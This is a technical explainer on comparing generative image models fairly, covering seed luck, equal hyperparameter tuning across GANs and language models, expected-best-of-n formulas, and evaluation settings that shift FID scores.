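Luck is the easier part to calculate. Suppose a team trains N copies of one recipe, so that the scores vary only by seed. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) derives the average score of the best copy. Let F(x) be the probability that one run scores x or lower, and f(x) the matching probability density. The lowest of N scores is above x only if all N are, which has probability (1 − F(x))^N. The average lowest score is therefore

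∫ x · N · f(x) · (1 − F(x))^(N−1) dx

If scores are normally distributed, this average is a fixed number of standard deviations below the mean. The table uses the mean of 34.74 and standard deviation of 0.44 that Dufour and colleagues measured for retrained copies of SiT-B/2.

| Runs tried | Expected best, in standard deviations below the mean | Expected gain in FID | Expected best FID |
|---|---|---|---|
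| 1 | 0 | 0 | 34.74 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.51 | 34.23 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.68 | 34.06 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 0.87 | 33.87 |

If two teams use the same recipe, but one trains this model 25 times and reports the best run while the other trains it once, the first will on average be ahead by 0.87, or 2.5%. The real data fit this calculation fairly well, since the best of the 25 copies averaged 33.75.

The gain grows slowly after the first few runs. Going from 1 run to 10 adds 0.68, but going from 10 to 25 adds only 0.19. As far as luck is concerned, it is therefore nearly fair to compare a model given 20 runs with one given 30, but not with one given a single run.

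The same problem affects public rankings of language models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by people's votes. Some companies could privately test several variants and publish only the best one, an option few companies knew about. In simulations with up to 50 private variants, this raised a company's expected score.

In a real search the settings differ too, and they usually matter far more than the seed, so the gain from searching can be much larger than in the table.

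### Seven GANs with 100 settings each

The best-known test of equal tuning is the study by Lucic and colleagues, which dates from the years when a new kind of GAN appeared every few months. They compared seven GANs that differ mainly in the loss:

- MM GAN uses the original contest, in which the generator lowers log(1 − D(G(z))).
- NS GAN, the "non-saturating" version, has the generator raise log D(G(z)) instead, which gives it a stronger signal when its images are poor.
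- LSGAN replaces the logarithms with squared errors.
- WGAN lets the discriminator output any number, and keeps it smooth by clipping its weights.
- WGAN-GP drops the clipping and penalizes the discriminator's gradient at points between real and generated images.
- DRAGAN adds a similar penalty to NS GAN, near the real images.
- BEGAN uses an autoencoder as the discriminator.

The comparison also included a variational autoencoder (VAE). All the GANs used the same two networks, except that BEGAN needed a different discriminator, which the researchers matched for size. The optimizer was always Adam, with a batch size of 64 and the same learning rate for both networks.

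For each model and data set, the researchers drew 100 combinations of settings at random. The learning rate ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01. The discriminator got either one or five updates for each generator update, and batch normalization (a rescaling of the signals inside a network) was on or off. Some models had additional settings, such as the strength of the gradient penalty, which ranged from 0.1 to 100. Each run's score was the lowest FID from its periodic checks, a form of checkpoint selection. Repeating the experiments would take about 6.85 years on one graphics processor of the time.

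The 100 scores also show what a team with a smaller budget could expect. To estimate the result of trying k settings, the researchers used the bootstrap:

1. Draw k of the 100 scores at random, allowing repeats, and note the lowest.
2. Do this 5,000 times.
3. Take the mean and standard deviation of the 5,000 lowest scores.

A budget curve plots that mean against k. No model's curve was clearly best overall, and at small budgets the models were too close to tell apart. A model with a worse curve could, given more trials, beat one with a better curve.

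Finally, the researchers took the best setting of each model and retrained it 50 times with new initial weights. These are the mean FIDs and standard deviations, without outlier runs:

| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM GAN | 9.8 ± 0.9 | 29.6 ± 1.6 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 65.6 ± 4.2 |
| NS GAN | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| LSGAN | 7.8 ± 0.6 | 30.7 ± 2.2 | 87.1 ± 47.5 | 53.9 ± 2.8 |
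| WGAN | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 ± 0.4 | 27.7 ± 1.2 | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 42.3 ± 3.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 22.9 ± 0.9 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 38.9 ± 0.9 |
| VAE | 23.8 ± 0.6 | 58.7 ± 1.2 | 155.7 ± 11.6 | 85.7 ± 3.8 |

WGAN-GP is the worst of the GANs on MNIST and the best on CelebA. A paper that tested only one of those data sets could honestly have ranked it last or first, depending on which one it used.

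Lucic and colleagues concluded that most of the models reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and that none consistently beats NS GAN. The table supports this only in part. WGAN's mean is lower than NS GAN's on all four data sets, and with 50 reruns the gaps on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA are far too large to be seed noise. A conference reviewer also pointed out that WGAN or WGAN-GP seemed to have the lowest FID everywhere. However, the error bars cover only reruns of one winning setting. A second random search, which nobody ran, might have found a better setting for NS GAN.

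The importance of tuning is clearer. In an appendix, the researchers trained WGAN with its recommended settings and got FIDs of 154.5 on CIFAR-10 and 97.9 on CelebA. After the search, the FIDs fell to 55.2 and 41.3. Those improvements are larger than the gap between the best and worst GAN on either data set. The recommended settings came from work with different networks, which probably explains some of the difference, but baselines in other people's papers usually have the same mismatch.

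They also tested an approach that needs less computation, in which a team tunes on one data set and reuses the hyperparameter ranges on others. They narrowed the ranges using the Fashion-MNIST results, then drew 50 settings from them for each data set. The ranges carried over well for NS GAN and less well for WGAN, so a team that tunes on one data set and reports results on another can reverse a ranking without knowing it.

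Another experiment used small pictures of triangles instead of photographs. With these, the researchers could measure directly how many generated shapes were valid and how many of the valid shapes the model could produce. NS GAN and WGAN did well on both measures, while BEGAN and the VAE did surprisingly badly. So the ranking of the GANs also depended on what the test measured.

### Objections to the study

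Lucic and colleagues acknowledged that they used only one network design and small images, and expected that larger networks on harder data might show larger differences between the models. They added that the best loss might change with the optimizer or the number of training steps. They searched at random because a well-tuned adaptive search, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings, would have needed too much computation.

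A conference reviewer objected that the search started from wide ranges instead of the values each model's inventors recommended, which might already be close to the best. WGAN-GP's inventors, for example, had reported that one set of values worked in many experiments. With a wide range, most of the 100 trials use poor settings, so a model that is excellent near its recommended settings may look ordinary.

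The published paper responds that recommended values don't exist for every data set, and that the community had already tuned some popular models more than others, so a search near the published values would favor those models. This is a good reason not to rely on recommended values alone, but it doesn't explain why they couldn't be included among the 100. After reading the reply, the reviewer still thought the search was not completely fair and the conclusions were too strong, but recommended publication.

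Another reviewer suggested the narrower claim that changing the loss while keeping the same network makes no significant difference. This claim fits the experiment better, because a GAN's inventors normally choose the network and the loss together.

### A second GAN study with recommended settings

Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, dealt with several of these objections. They tried 24 combinations of settings from the literature, covering three learning rates, two penalty strengths and four choices for the optimizer and the number of discriminator updates. They then ran an adaptive search over wider ranges, with 12 rounds of 10 settings each for one discriminator update and the same for five, which added 240 settings. They also used larger networks of two designs and bigger images, including bedrooms and celebrity faces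 at 128 × 128 pixels.

Their budget curves imitate a practitioner who first tries the published settings and then explores. Each curve shows the lowest FID at each budget, averaged over 1,000 repetitions of this process. With the non-saturating loss and a gradient penalty, it took at least six settings to get an FID below 100. With spectral normalization, which divides each weight matrix by its largest stretching factor, two settings were enough to get a better score.

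Spectral normalization improved the results with both network designs. The gradient penalty sometimes helped but needed more tuning. For a small budget, Kurach and colleagues recommended the non-saturating loss with spectral normalization. Some of the 24 published settings came from the paper that introduced spectral normalization, which may have given the method an advantage at small budgets.

This somewhat changes the lesson of the first study, since spectral normalization still came out ahead under equal tuning, and did so with fewer trials. Reporting only the best score omits the number of trials, which matters because a method that reaches a good score in two trials is more useful to most people than one that needs fifty, even if both eventually reach the same score.

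### The same problem in language models

Researchers on language models found a similar problem with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard design since the 1990s. Newer designs had beaten it in published tables. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) gave the LSTM and two rivals the same automatic tuner and the same limit on the number of weights. The rivals were the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, a design found by automated search.

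The table gives test perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better.

| Model | Earlier published score (size) | Score after equal tuning (24 million weights) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million) | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 |

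Tuning changed the published ranking, from best to worst, from NAS, RHN, LSTM to LSTM, NAS, RHN. The LSTM improved by 10.7 points and the RHN by only 3.2, probably because the RHN's inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly.

The LSTM's lead over NAS is less secure than it looks, because Melis and colleagues tried LSTMs with one, two and four layers but only one version of NAS. With one layer each, the models were effectively tied, at 59.5 for the LSTM and 59.7 for NAS (lower is better). On a second data set, Wikitext-2, the single-layer LSTM clearly won, with 65.9 against 69.8 for NAS.

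They also checked how much of the tuner's success was luck by retraining the best settings with new seeds. Retraining typically moved the score by about 0.4 on the Penn Treebank, so they treated a gap of 1.0 as reliable. The tuner's chosen runs were only about one standard deviation better than the average rerun. If all of the roughly 1,500 trials the tuner needed had used equally good settings, the best run would be more than three standard deviations better than average. The tuner probably had few chances to pick a lucky run because few of its trials were close to the best settings.

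Reusing settings from another data set hurt performance. An LSTM with settings tuned for the Penn Treebank scored 76.3 on Wikitext-2, compared with 65.9 after tuning on Wikitext-2 itself (lower is better). That 10-point gap is larger than the gap between the LSTM and either rival.

An adaptive tuner reaches good settings with far fewer trials than a grid. A full grid over six settings with five values each has 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Melis and colleagues give the number as nearly 8,000, apparently because they computed 6⁵.

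### What later comparisons found

Later work has mostly confirmed that a well-tuned baseline is hard to beat, with some exceptions. Bolatov and colleagues gave each of their seven optimizers 100 trials on two of their diffusion tasks and 50 on the other two. On character-level text and face images, no optimizer clearly beat AdamW. On small molecules, three beat it, but by less than 0.3%. On news text, Muon and MARS-M beat it by a large margin, with perplexities of 61.6 and 62.2 against 68.2 for AdamW.

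The ranking changed from task to task so, as with WGAN-GP, a win on one task doesn't predict a win on another. SOAP, another optimizer, came second, first, fifth and fourth on the four tasks. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.43 or lower for five of the six pairs of tasks.

The search in this benchmark ran each trial for only 20% of the full training length, which risks the mismatch that Dumont and colleagues found with their physics GANs. Ten of the selected values were at the edge of the search range, so better values may lie outside it. The researchers widened the range in these cases, but they never searched the wider range for some of the face-image settings. The news-text ranking is provisional because its runs lasted only 3% as long as those in the original papers.

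A comparison can also be unfair because someone reimplemented a baseline badly. *StudioGAN* (Kang, Shin and Park, 2022) avoids this by training a range of well-known GANs with the same training and evaluation code. Each GAN still needs settings that suit it, so shared code doesn't replace tuning.

### Expected score at a given budget

The bootstrap in the GAN study needs thousands of random draws, but there is an exact formula for the result. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed it for language models, where higher scores are usually better. For FID, where lower is better, it becomes

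expected best of n trials = Σ v × [P(V ≥ v)ⁿ − P(V > v)ⁿ]

The sum runs over the team's observed scores v, and P(V ≥ v) is the share of all its trials that scored v or worse. The probability that n randomly drawn trials all score v or worse is P(V ≥ v)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that all of them are strictly worse leaves the probability that the best of the n is exactly v. One printed step of the original derivation divides by n instead of the total number of trials. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) restates the derivation because of inaccuracies in the original.

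The formula treats each observed score as if the team could draw it more than once. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that, on average, this makes a method look worse than it is. Their correction finds the best score in every possible group of n different trials and averages those scores.

Suppose a team tries five settings of model A and gets FIDs of 21, 22, 23, 24 and 25, while five settings of model B give 18, 22, 30, 38 and 47. B's best result is better than A's, but B is easier to tune badly.

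| Trials | A, original formula | B, original formula | A, corrected | B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0 | 31.0 | 23.0 | 31.0 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 25.1 | 22.0 | 23.6 |
| 3 | 21.8 | 22.4 | 21.5 | 20.4 |
| 4 | 21.6 | 20.9 | 21.2 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 21.4 | 20.0 | 21.0 | 18.0 |

A is the better choice for one or two trials, and B is better for four or five. At three trials, the two formulas give different answers. The original formula gives B a worse result than the other formula does, because B's average depends heavily on one very good setting, which sampling with replacement often misses.

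Tang and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in simulations based on real text classifiers. They also found that, at a budget of 20 trials, bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70%. The GAN study's bootstrap has the same problem, since at a budget of 100, a sample of 100 scores drawn with replacement from the 100 original runs omits the best run 37% of the time.

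Either version requires randomly drawn trials, because an adaptive search or hand-tuning makes later trials depend on earlier ones, which invalidates the calculation. A curve also can't extend beyond the number of trials the team ran, and it depends on the ranges they searched.

Dodge and colleagues found several real comparisons in which the better model depended on the tuning budget. On a sentiment task with 50 trials per model, logistic regression, a simple classifier, outperformed a neural network for budgets below about ten trials but did worse for larger ones. They also estimated that matching a question-answering model's published score by random search would take about 55 trials, or 18 days on one processor. The original paper had reported no such search.

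### Ten learning rates with ten seeds each

Variation between seeds also limits how precisely a team can tune. Dufour and colleagues tested ten learning rates between 0.00005 and 0.0005, each about 1.3 times the one before. They trained SiT models of four sizes with ten seeds at each rate, about 400 networks in all, each for 100,000 steps (20 epochs). They set the rates using μP, which scales a network's weights and updates so that the best learning rate should not change with width.

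The researchers scored every network without guidance and with a guidance strength chosen for each network and each set of generated images. To choose it, they compared two strengths between 1 and 2, discarded the part of the range between the worse one and its nearer end, and repeated this until the range was about 0.01 wide. Each search took around 14 FID calculations.

With tuned guidance, the best learning rate was 0.00023 or 0.0003, depending on the model size. The rates on either side gave scores within the range of the ten seeds at the best rate. Dufour and colleagues therefore describe the best learning rate as a window spanning a factor of about 1.7, within which three neighbouring rates can't be told apart.

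Their appendix makes this less clear-cut. When they resampled the seeds, one rate came out best 83% to 97% of the time for each of the three smaller models. For SiT-XL, three different rates came out best 51%, 28% and 21% of the time. Both results can hold because overlapping ranges are a weak test of whether two rates differ. Changing the seed moved the score by about 2% at these rates, which is enough to hide a small difference between two single runs. Averaging ten runs reduces the typical error to about 0.6%, which is often enough to show the difference.

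Most teams try each learning rate once, so the three rates are hard to tell apart. If a team tries all three once and reports the best, its result improves by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, or 1.7%, even if the rates are equally good. A baseline run at only one rate doesn't get that improvement.

Without guidance, the sweep favored a different learning rate, because average FID kept improving up to 0.0005, the highest rate tested. At that rate, three of the ten SiT-S runs and one of the ten SiT-XL runs broke down. The plotted average for SiT-S leaves out the failed runs, so its curve looks best at the rate where training is least reliable. For SiT-B and SiT-L, choosing the rate by unguided FID made the guided score 7.7% to 11.5% worse than it could have been.

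A single run at a learning rate of 0.0005 would most likely produce a very good unguided score, and the team would have no sign that the recipe was unstable. All these runs were short, so the best learning rate for 800 epochs could be different.

### Author settings, equal trials or equal compute

Comparing models at their published settings takes the least work, and recent papers still do it. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) retrained three of the several methods it compares against, using the released code, default settings and one seed each, and changed only one method's batch size to match the others. *Understanding Latent Flow Models for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2026) also kept the baselines' defaults, except that it used similar numbers of epochs, batch sizes and network sizes.

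Default settings are reasonable when the baseline runs on the data and network its developers used. For example, SiT's comparison with DiT used DiT's own settings for both models, which if anything favoured DiT. On new data the defaults can be far from the best, as they were for WGAN, which scored 154.5, while the new model's settings usually suit the data in the paper.

Giving every model the same number of trials is fairer, but trying 100 combinations of settings for each of two models takes 200 training runs before the final comparison starts. A model with many settings needs more trials to find a good combination, so an equal number of trials puts it at a disadvantage. Lucic and colleagues consider this fair, since anyone who uses the model will face the same difficulty. The ranges searched matter as much as the number of trials. Years of experience have narrowed the sensible ranges for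 a popular model, while a new one may need a wide search. Dodge and colleagues doubt that there is a simple way to adjust for this.

Equal numbers of trials can also take very unequal amounts of processor time. In Bolatov and colleagues' face-image task, a training step took nearly three times as long with SOAP as with AdamW, although the two did almost the same amount of arithmetic. Fifty trials of SOAP therefore used about as much processor time as 145 of AdamW.

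One way to equalize tuning effort is to give each model the same number of GPU-hours. This suits readers who want the best model they can get on a fixed budget. However, how much tuning fits in a GPU-hour depends on the code and hardware, and a slow method may get too few trials to find good settings.

For most image papers, the best compromise is to give each model the same modest number of tuning trials. A team can include the published settings among the trials, draw the rest at random from the same kind of range for both models, and retrain the best settings for each model with new seeds. If full-sized runs take too much compute, the team can tune a smaller version of each model. In Dufour and colleagues' sweep, the learning rate that worked best with guidance was within one step of the same value for all four model sizes. Tuning a smaller version works only for models that use μP or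 a similar scaling, and settings other than the learning rate may not carry over.

Unequal tuning is hard to detect from a finished paper, because most papers leave out the search. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 language-processing papers from a 2018 conference. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best settings found, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched. One warning sign is a baseline that scores worse than in its own paper on the same data. Another is a new model that uses different settings for each data set while the baseline uses the same settings throughout. A best value at the edge of the range means the search stopped too early.

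A comparison with known but unequal tuning budgets is more convincing when the model with fewer trials wins, because more tuning would only have increased its lead. If the other model wins, its extra tuning may be the whole reason.

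## Scoring every model in the same way

Two people can score the same trained model and get very different results. The paper on FineGAN, a GAN that generates pictures of birds, gives an FID of 11.25. A user generated 30,000 images with the released model, without retraining it, and got 22.08. The user had compared the model's 128 × 128 images with full-size bird photographs. Shrinking the photographs to 128 × 128 before scoring lowered the FID to 12.39, which removed about 90% of the gap.

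The project's reply added that the photographs should also be cropped around the bird, and that the remaining difference could be normal variation. The user's Inception Score was still 43.2, compared with the published 52.5 (higher is better). The only advice about this gap was to check how the images had been generated, and the exchange ended without an explanation.

Most differences in evaluation change scores by much less than ten points, but most gaps between good models are also that small. A baseline score copied from another paper depends on that paper's evaluation settings.

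### Real images, resizing and software

The Inception network takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, so the scoring program has to resize images of any other size. If a row of pixels alternates between black and white, halving its length by keeping every second pixel can give a solid black row, while averaging neighbours gives a grey one. The black row is an example of aliasing, a false pattern that appears when a program shrinks an image without smoothing it first.

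*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) summarizes a study by Parmar and colleagues, which found that resizing functions in common deep-learning libraries often cause aliasing. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) adds that inconsistent choices of this kind can change FID a great deal, however good the model is. Dufour and colleagues describe the shifts from resizing and JPEG compression as comparable to the gains that new papers claim. Parmar and colleagues released a standard program, clean-fid, to deal with this, but it only helps if a team uses it for every model in the table.

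Recent ImageNet papers still use different software to score models. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026) uses the torch-fidelity library, while *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) uses the code and stored statistics released with ADM, an earlier diffusion model. Either is reasonable, as long as a comparison uses the same one for both models.

The choice of real images used to compute FID can also change how models rank. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* compares a new way of turning images into tokens with the standard way, after 300 epochs of training on ImageNet. Against the training images, the new method had an FID of 5.21 and the standard method 5.92. Against the validation images, which neither model had seen, the scores were 6.09 and 6.03, so the new method no longer led. An older released model, trained on ten crops of each image, tied with the new method against the training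 images (5.20) but beat it against the validation images (5.86).

The new method's lead may come partly from matching the training images more closely. However, the researchers also set the guidance strength differently in the two comparisons. They chose it separately for each run when scoring against the training images, but used the same strength for both methods when scoring against the validation images.

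### How many images

FID computed from a limited number of images is too high on average. With a single feature, the mean of N generated images differs from the model's true mean by a random error with variance σ²/N. FID squares the difference between the means, so this error adds σ²/N to the score on average, and even a perfect model would score above 0. The estimated covariances add a similar error, and FID uses 2,048 features.

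Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the average FID from N images is approximately

FID∞ + K/N

where FID∞ is the score from unlimited images and K depends on the model. Using the same N for both models therefore doesn't remove the problem. In this invented example, model A is better but has a larger K:

| Invented FID scores | K | 25,000 images | 50,000 images | Unlimited images |
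|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20,000 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Model B | 5,000 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.2 |

Chong and Forsyth found that K varied greatly between GANs. Even two GANs with the same architecture, trained separately, swapped ranks as N changed. They proposed computing FID at several values of N, plotting the scores against 1/N and extending a straight line through them to 1/N = 0. With only two points, at 25,000 and 50,000 images, the estimate is twice the 50,000-image score minus the 25,000-image score, which gives the correct 5.0 for model A.

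The conclusion that FID comparisons at a fixed number of images are never reliable is probably too strong. *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026) scored eight combinations of sampler and step count with both 25,000 and 50,000 images. FIDs averaged 0.66 higher with the smaller sets (standard deviation 0.16), but the ranking was identical. The bias from sample size can reorder models only if their scores are close. Unrelated models may differ more in this bias than these eight settings did.

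Comparing FIDs is riskier when they come from much smaller image sets. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, computed FIDs from different numbers of images throughout a diffusion model's training. The correlation with the 50,000-image scores was 0.999 for the 25,000-image scores but only 0.897 for the 5,000-image scores. A set of 2,048 images or fewer is too small to estimate the full covariance matrix. *Controllable and Compositional Generation with Latent-Space Energy-Based Models* (2021) reports an FID of 20.87 for StyleGAN2, a face generator, from only 1,000 images, and correctly notes that this isn't comparable with the published score.

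Berthet and colleagues propose a replacement for FID that projects the features onto random directions, sorts the values along each and compares them in order. They found that their score computed on 5,000 images could replace FID computed on 50,000. Most published baselines currently have only an FID score.

### Sampler and number of steps

A diffusion or flow-matching model gives a direction at each noise level, and a solver follows those directions to an image. Euler's method, the simplest, takes a step of size h in the current direction v:

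new x = x + h·v(x)

Heun's method takes an Euler step as a trial, evaluates the network at the end point to get a second direction, and then repeats the step from the starting point using the average of the two directions. This takes two network evaluations per step instead of one, but it follows a curved path more closely. For example, if v(x) = x and x starts at 1, the exact answer after one unit of time is 2.718. Four Euler steps give 2.441, and two Heun steps, which also need four evaluations, give 2.641.

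With too few sampling steps, FID includes the solver's error as well as the model's. In *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?*, FID with Heun's method levelled off near 2.79 at 25 evaluations, so any remaining error came from the network. A team can check for solver error by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether FID changes.

Published comparisons use different solvers and step counts. Zhou and colleagues use 250 steps of a stochastic sampler for DiT and SiT, but 125 Heun steps for LightningDiT. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* uses 50 Euler steps. Zhou and colleagues list an unguided FID of 8.61 for the fully trained SiT-XL/2, while other tables give 8.3 for the same training length. The most likely cause of this 4% difference is the sampling settings.

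Two settings may help explain why Dufour and colleagues' copies of SiT-B/2 all scored worse than the published model. Their sampler adds no noise, unlike the one Zhou and colleagues used for the same model. Their appendix also describes the real set as 50,000 training images rather than all 1.28 million, and a smaller real set raises FID in the same way as a smaller generated set does.

### Guidance strength

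Guidance usually changes FID more than any other evaluation setting. Internal guidance, a method from Zhou and colleagues, trains an intermediate layer to make its own, weaker prediction, then pushes the final prediction away from it during sampling. For a small SiT model, the FID was 30.60 without guidance, 17.38 at a strength of 1.9 and 18.53 at 2.3. Switching guidance off at low noise levels lowered the FID at 2.3 to 16.19, the best score. The best strength therefore depends on the noise levels at which guidance is active.

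A column headed "without CFG" (classifier-free guidance) can still include models that use other kinds of guidance. In Zhou and colleagues' main table, SiT with internal guidance scores 1.75 without CFG after 800 epochs, while REPA, which uses no guidance, scores 5.90 (lower is better). When both use CFG, REPA is slightly ahead, with 1.42 against 1.46. Internal guidance needs almost no extra computation during sampling, but that advantage doesn't show that the trained model is better.

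Using the same guidance strength for all models can also hide or exaggerate a difference between them. In *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens*, the new method's FID after 100 epochs was 13% to 19% lower at strengths up to 2.0, but at 2.5 to 3.0 the difference was within the variation between seeds. Tuning the strength separately for each model is fairer if every model gets the same search. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* tries 16 strengths from 1.0 to 4.0, in steps of 0.2, and reports the best for each model.

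### Golden-section search

Instead of a grid of strengths, Dufour and colleagues used golden-section search, the method that also chose the guidance in their learning-rate sweep. It finds the lowest point of a curve with few measurements:

1. Start with the range from 1 to 2 and place two test strengths in it, each 61.8% of the way from one end. These are 1.382 and 1.618.
2. Generate 50,000 images at each strength and compute both FIDs.
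3. Discard the part of the range between the worse strength and the end nearest to it.
4. Place two test strengths in the remaining range by the same rule. One of them is always the better strength from before, so only one new FID is needed.
5. Repeat until the range is less than 0.01 wide, and use its midpoint.

Here are the first four rounds for an invented model whose best strength is 1.45:

| Range | Lower test strength (FID) | Upper test strength (FID) | Range kept |
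|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1.382 (7.63) | 1.618 (8.81) | 1 to 1.618 |
| 1 to 1.618 | 1.236 (9.69) | 1.382 (7.63) | 1.236 to 1.618 |
| 1.236 to 1.618 | 1.382 (7.63) | 1.472 (7.42) | 1.382 to 1.618 |
| 1.382 to 1.618 | 1.472 (7.42) | 1.528 (7.70) | 1.382 to 1.528 |

Each round shrinks the range to 61.8% of its width, so ten rounds are enough. In theory this takes 12 FID calculations, but in practice the median was 14. A grid with steps of 0.01 would need 101. Even so, 14 calculations require generating 700,000 images for one score.

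Dufour and colleagues ran a separate search for every combination of their 25 SiT-B/2 models and ten sampling seeds:

| | Unguided | Tuned guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean FID | 34.74 | 7.42 |
| Standard deviation between models | 0.438 (1.26%) | 0.050 (0.67%) |
| Standard deviation within a model | 0.137 | 0.027 |
| Ratio of the two deviations | 3.2 | 1.9 |

Tuning the guidance strength for each retrained copy roughly halved the relative spread between copies, which makes smaller differences between methods detectable. One reason may be that a well-suited strength compensates for some of a copy's faults. But Dufour and colleagues compared tuned guidance only with no guidance. A single fixed strength for all 25 models might also have narrowed the spread, with far less computation.

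Guidance also changed the order of the models. The Spearman correlation between the unguided and guided rankings was 0.73, and 8 of the 25 models moved by at least five places. Sampling noise can't explain much of this. Each model's score is an average over ten sampling seeds, which leaves an error of about 0.009 in the guided scores, far below the 0.050 spread between models. A team that picks its best model by unguided FID and then reports a guided score may therefore miss the model that is best with guidance.

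The search finds the best guidance strength only if FID has a single low point. Dufour and colleagues prove that it does, assuming that guidance shifts the average of the generated features but leaves their spread unchanged. But one of the main effects of strong guidance is to make images less varied, which the proof leaves out. The 250 searches ended close together, with a standard deviation of 0.045 in the chosen strength. This is reassuring, but the searches all started from the same two points, so they could all have stopped at the same wrong low point.

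Their appendix gives an average best strength of only about 1.03, which is hard to reconcile with a drop in FID from 34.7 to 7.4. Anyone who repeats the search should therefore record the strengths it finds. Starting with a wider range than 1 to 2 would also help, because the search can't find a best strength outside its range.

Each search also tuned the guidance strength on the same sampling seed used for its reported score, which makes that score slightly too good, as with checkpoint selection. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* largely avoids this by choosing the strength on 10,000 images and reporting the FID from 50,000.

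### How class labels are drawn

ImageNet models generate an image for a given class, so scoring a model on 50,000 images requires choosing 50,000 labels. DiT, SiT and REPA used labels drawn uniformly at random from the 1,000 classes. Other papers generate exactly 50 images per class.

*Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* takes the second approach for its own model, which generates the features of a frozen image-recognition network and decodes them into an image. To make the comparison fair, the researchers scored their model and several older ones both ways. DDT is a diffusion transformer with a separate encoder and decoder, and REPA-E is a version of REPA that also trains the image compressor.

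| Model | Unguided, random labels | Unguided, 50 per class | Guided, random labels | Guided, 50 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT | 8.61 | 8.54 | 2.06 | 1.95 |
| REPA | 5.90 | 5.78 | 1.42 | 1.29 |
| DDT | – | 6.27 | 1.40 | 1.26 |
| REPA-E | 1.83 | 1.70 | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| The paper's own model | 1.60 | 1.51 | 1.28 | 1.13 |

Using equal class counts instead of random labels lowered the FID in every case where both scores exist. Without guidance, the order of the models stays the same. With guidance, the top two swap places: REPA-E leads by 0.02 with random labels, and the paper's new model leads by 0.02 with 50 samples per class. Both gaps are about as small as the differences between retrained copies of one model, so neither is good evidence that one model is better. But comparing the new model's 1.13 with REPA-E's published 1.26 would show a lead of 0.13, nearly all of it due to the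 difference in labels.

Random labels probably raise FID because they make the class counts uneven. With 50,000 random labels, a class gets 50 images on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. The rarest class typically gets around 30 and the most common over 70. The generated set then has the wrong mix of classes, which worsens the model's score even though the model didn't choose the labels. ImageNet's classes are nearly equal in size, with 895 of the 1,000 having exactly 1,300 training images, or about 51 in a set of 50,000. The researchers suggest that equal counts give better scores partly because they are closer to this mix.

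This explanation also fits the size of the effect, between 0.07 and 0.15 for every model. That is under 1% of SiT's unguided score but about 10% of the best guided ones, so the choice of labels matters more now that models have improved. *Adversarial Flow Models* likewise puts the advantage of balanced labels at about 0.1. Many papers don't state how they drew their labels, so its table uses balanced scores where a paper explicitly gives them and the original scores otherwise. Small gaps in that table may therefore come from the labels.

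Balanced labels improve FID without improving the images themselves. In *AlphaFlow* (2025), they cut FID by up to 10% but barely changed the same kind of distance computed with DINOv2 or with CLIP, a network trained on captioned images. The researchers take this as a reason to move away from FID. Until the field does, teams have to use the same labels for every model they compare.

Comparing headline scores from different papers can easily put models in the wrong order, because the scores may come from different ways of choosing class labels. With random labels, the best model from Zhou and colleagues scores 1.19 and the representation-autoencoder model scores 1.28 (lower is better). The latter's headline score is 1.13, but that was not measured with random labels. Similarly, with 50 images per class, REPA-E scores 1.15 and the image generator xAR-H scores 1.24, but REPA-E's score without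 this balancing is 1.26, which makes it look worse than xAR-H.

Equal counts per class are right only when the real images are evenly divided among the classes. *Controllable and Compositional Generation with Latent-Space Energy-Based Models* generates faces with chosen attributes, and its real set has at least five times as many faces without glasses as with them. Drawing the attributes evenly would produce too many faces with glasses, so the researchers draw them from the training set. On ImageNet, the closest match would be a fixed number of images per class in proportion to the training set, about 29 for the smallest class and 51 for the largest.

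### Testing the scoring program

The simplest way to test an evaluation is to score a released model whose FID is already published, as the FineGAN user did. If the two scores differ, changing one setting at a time usually finds the cause, and the real images are a good place to start. If they still differ, the team can score the baseline and its own model with the same program and print the baseline's published score alongside.

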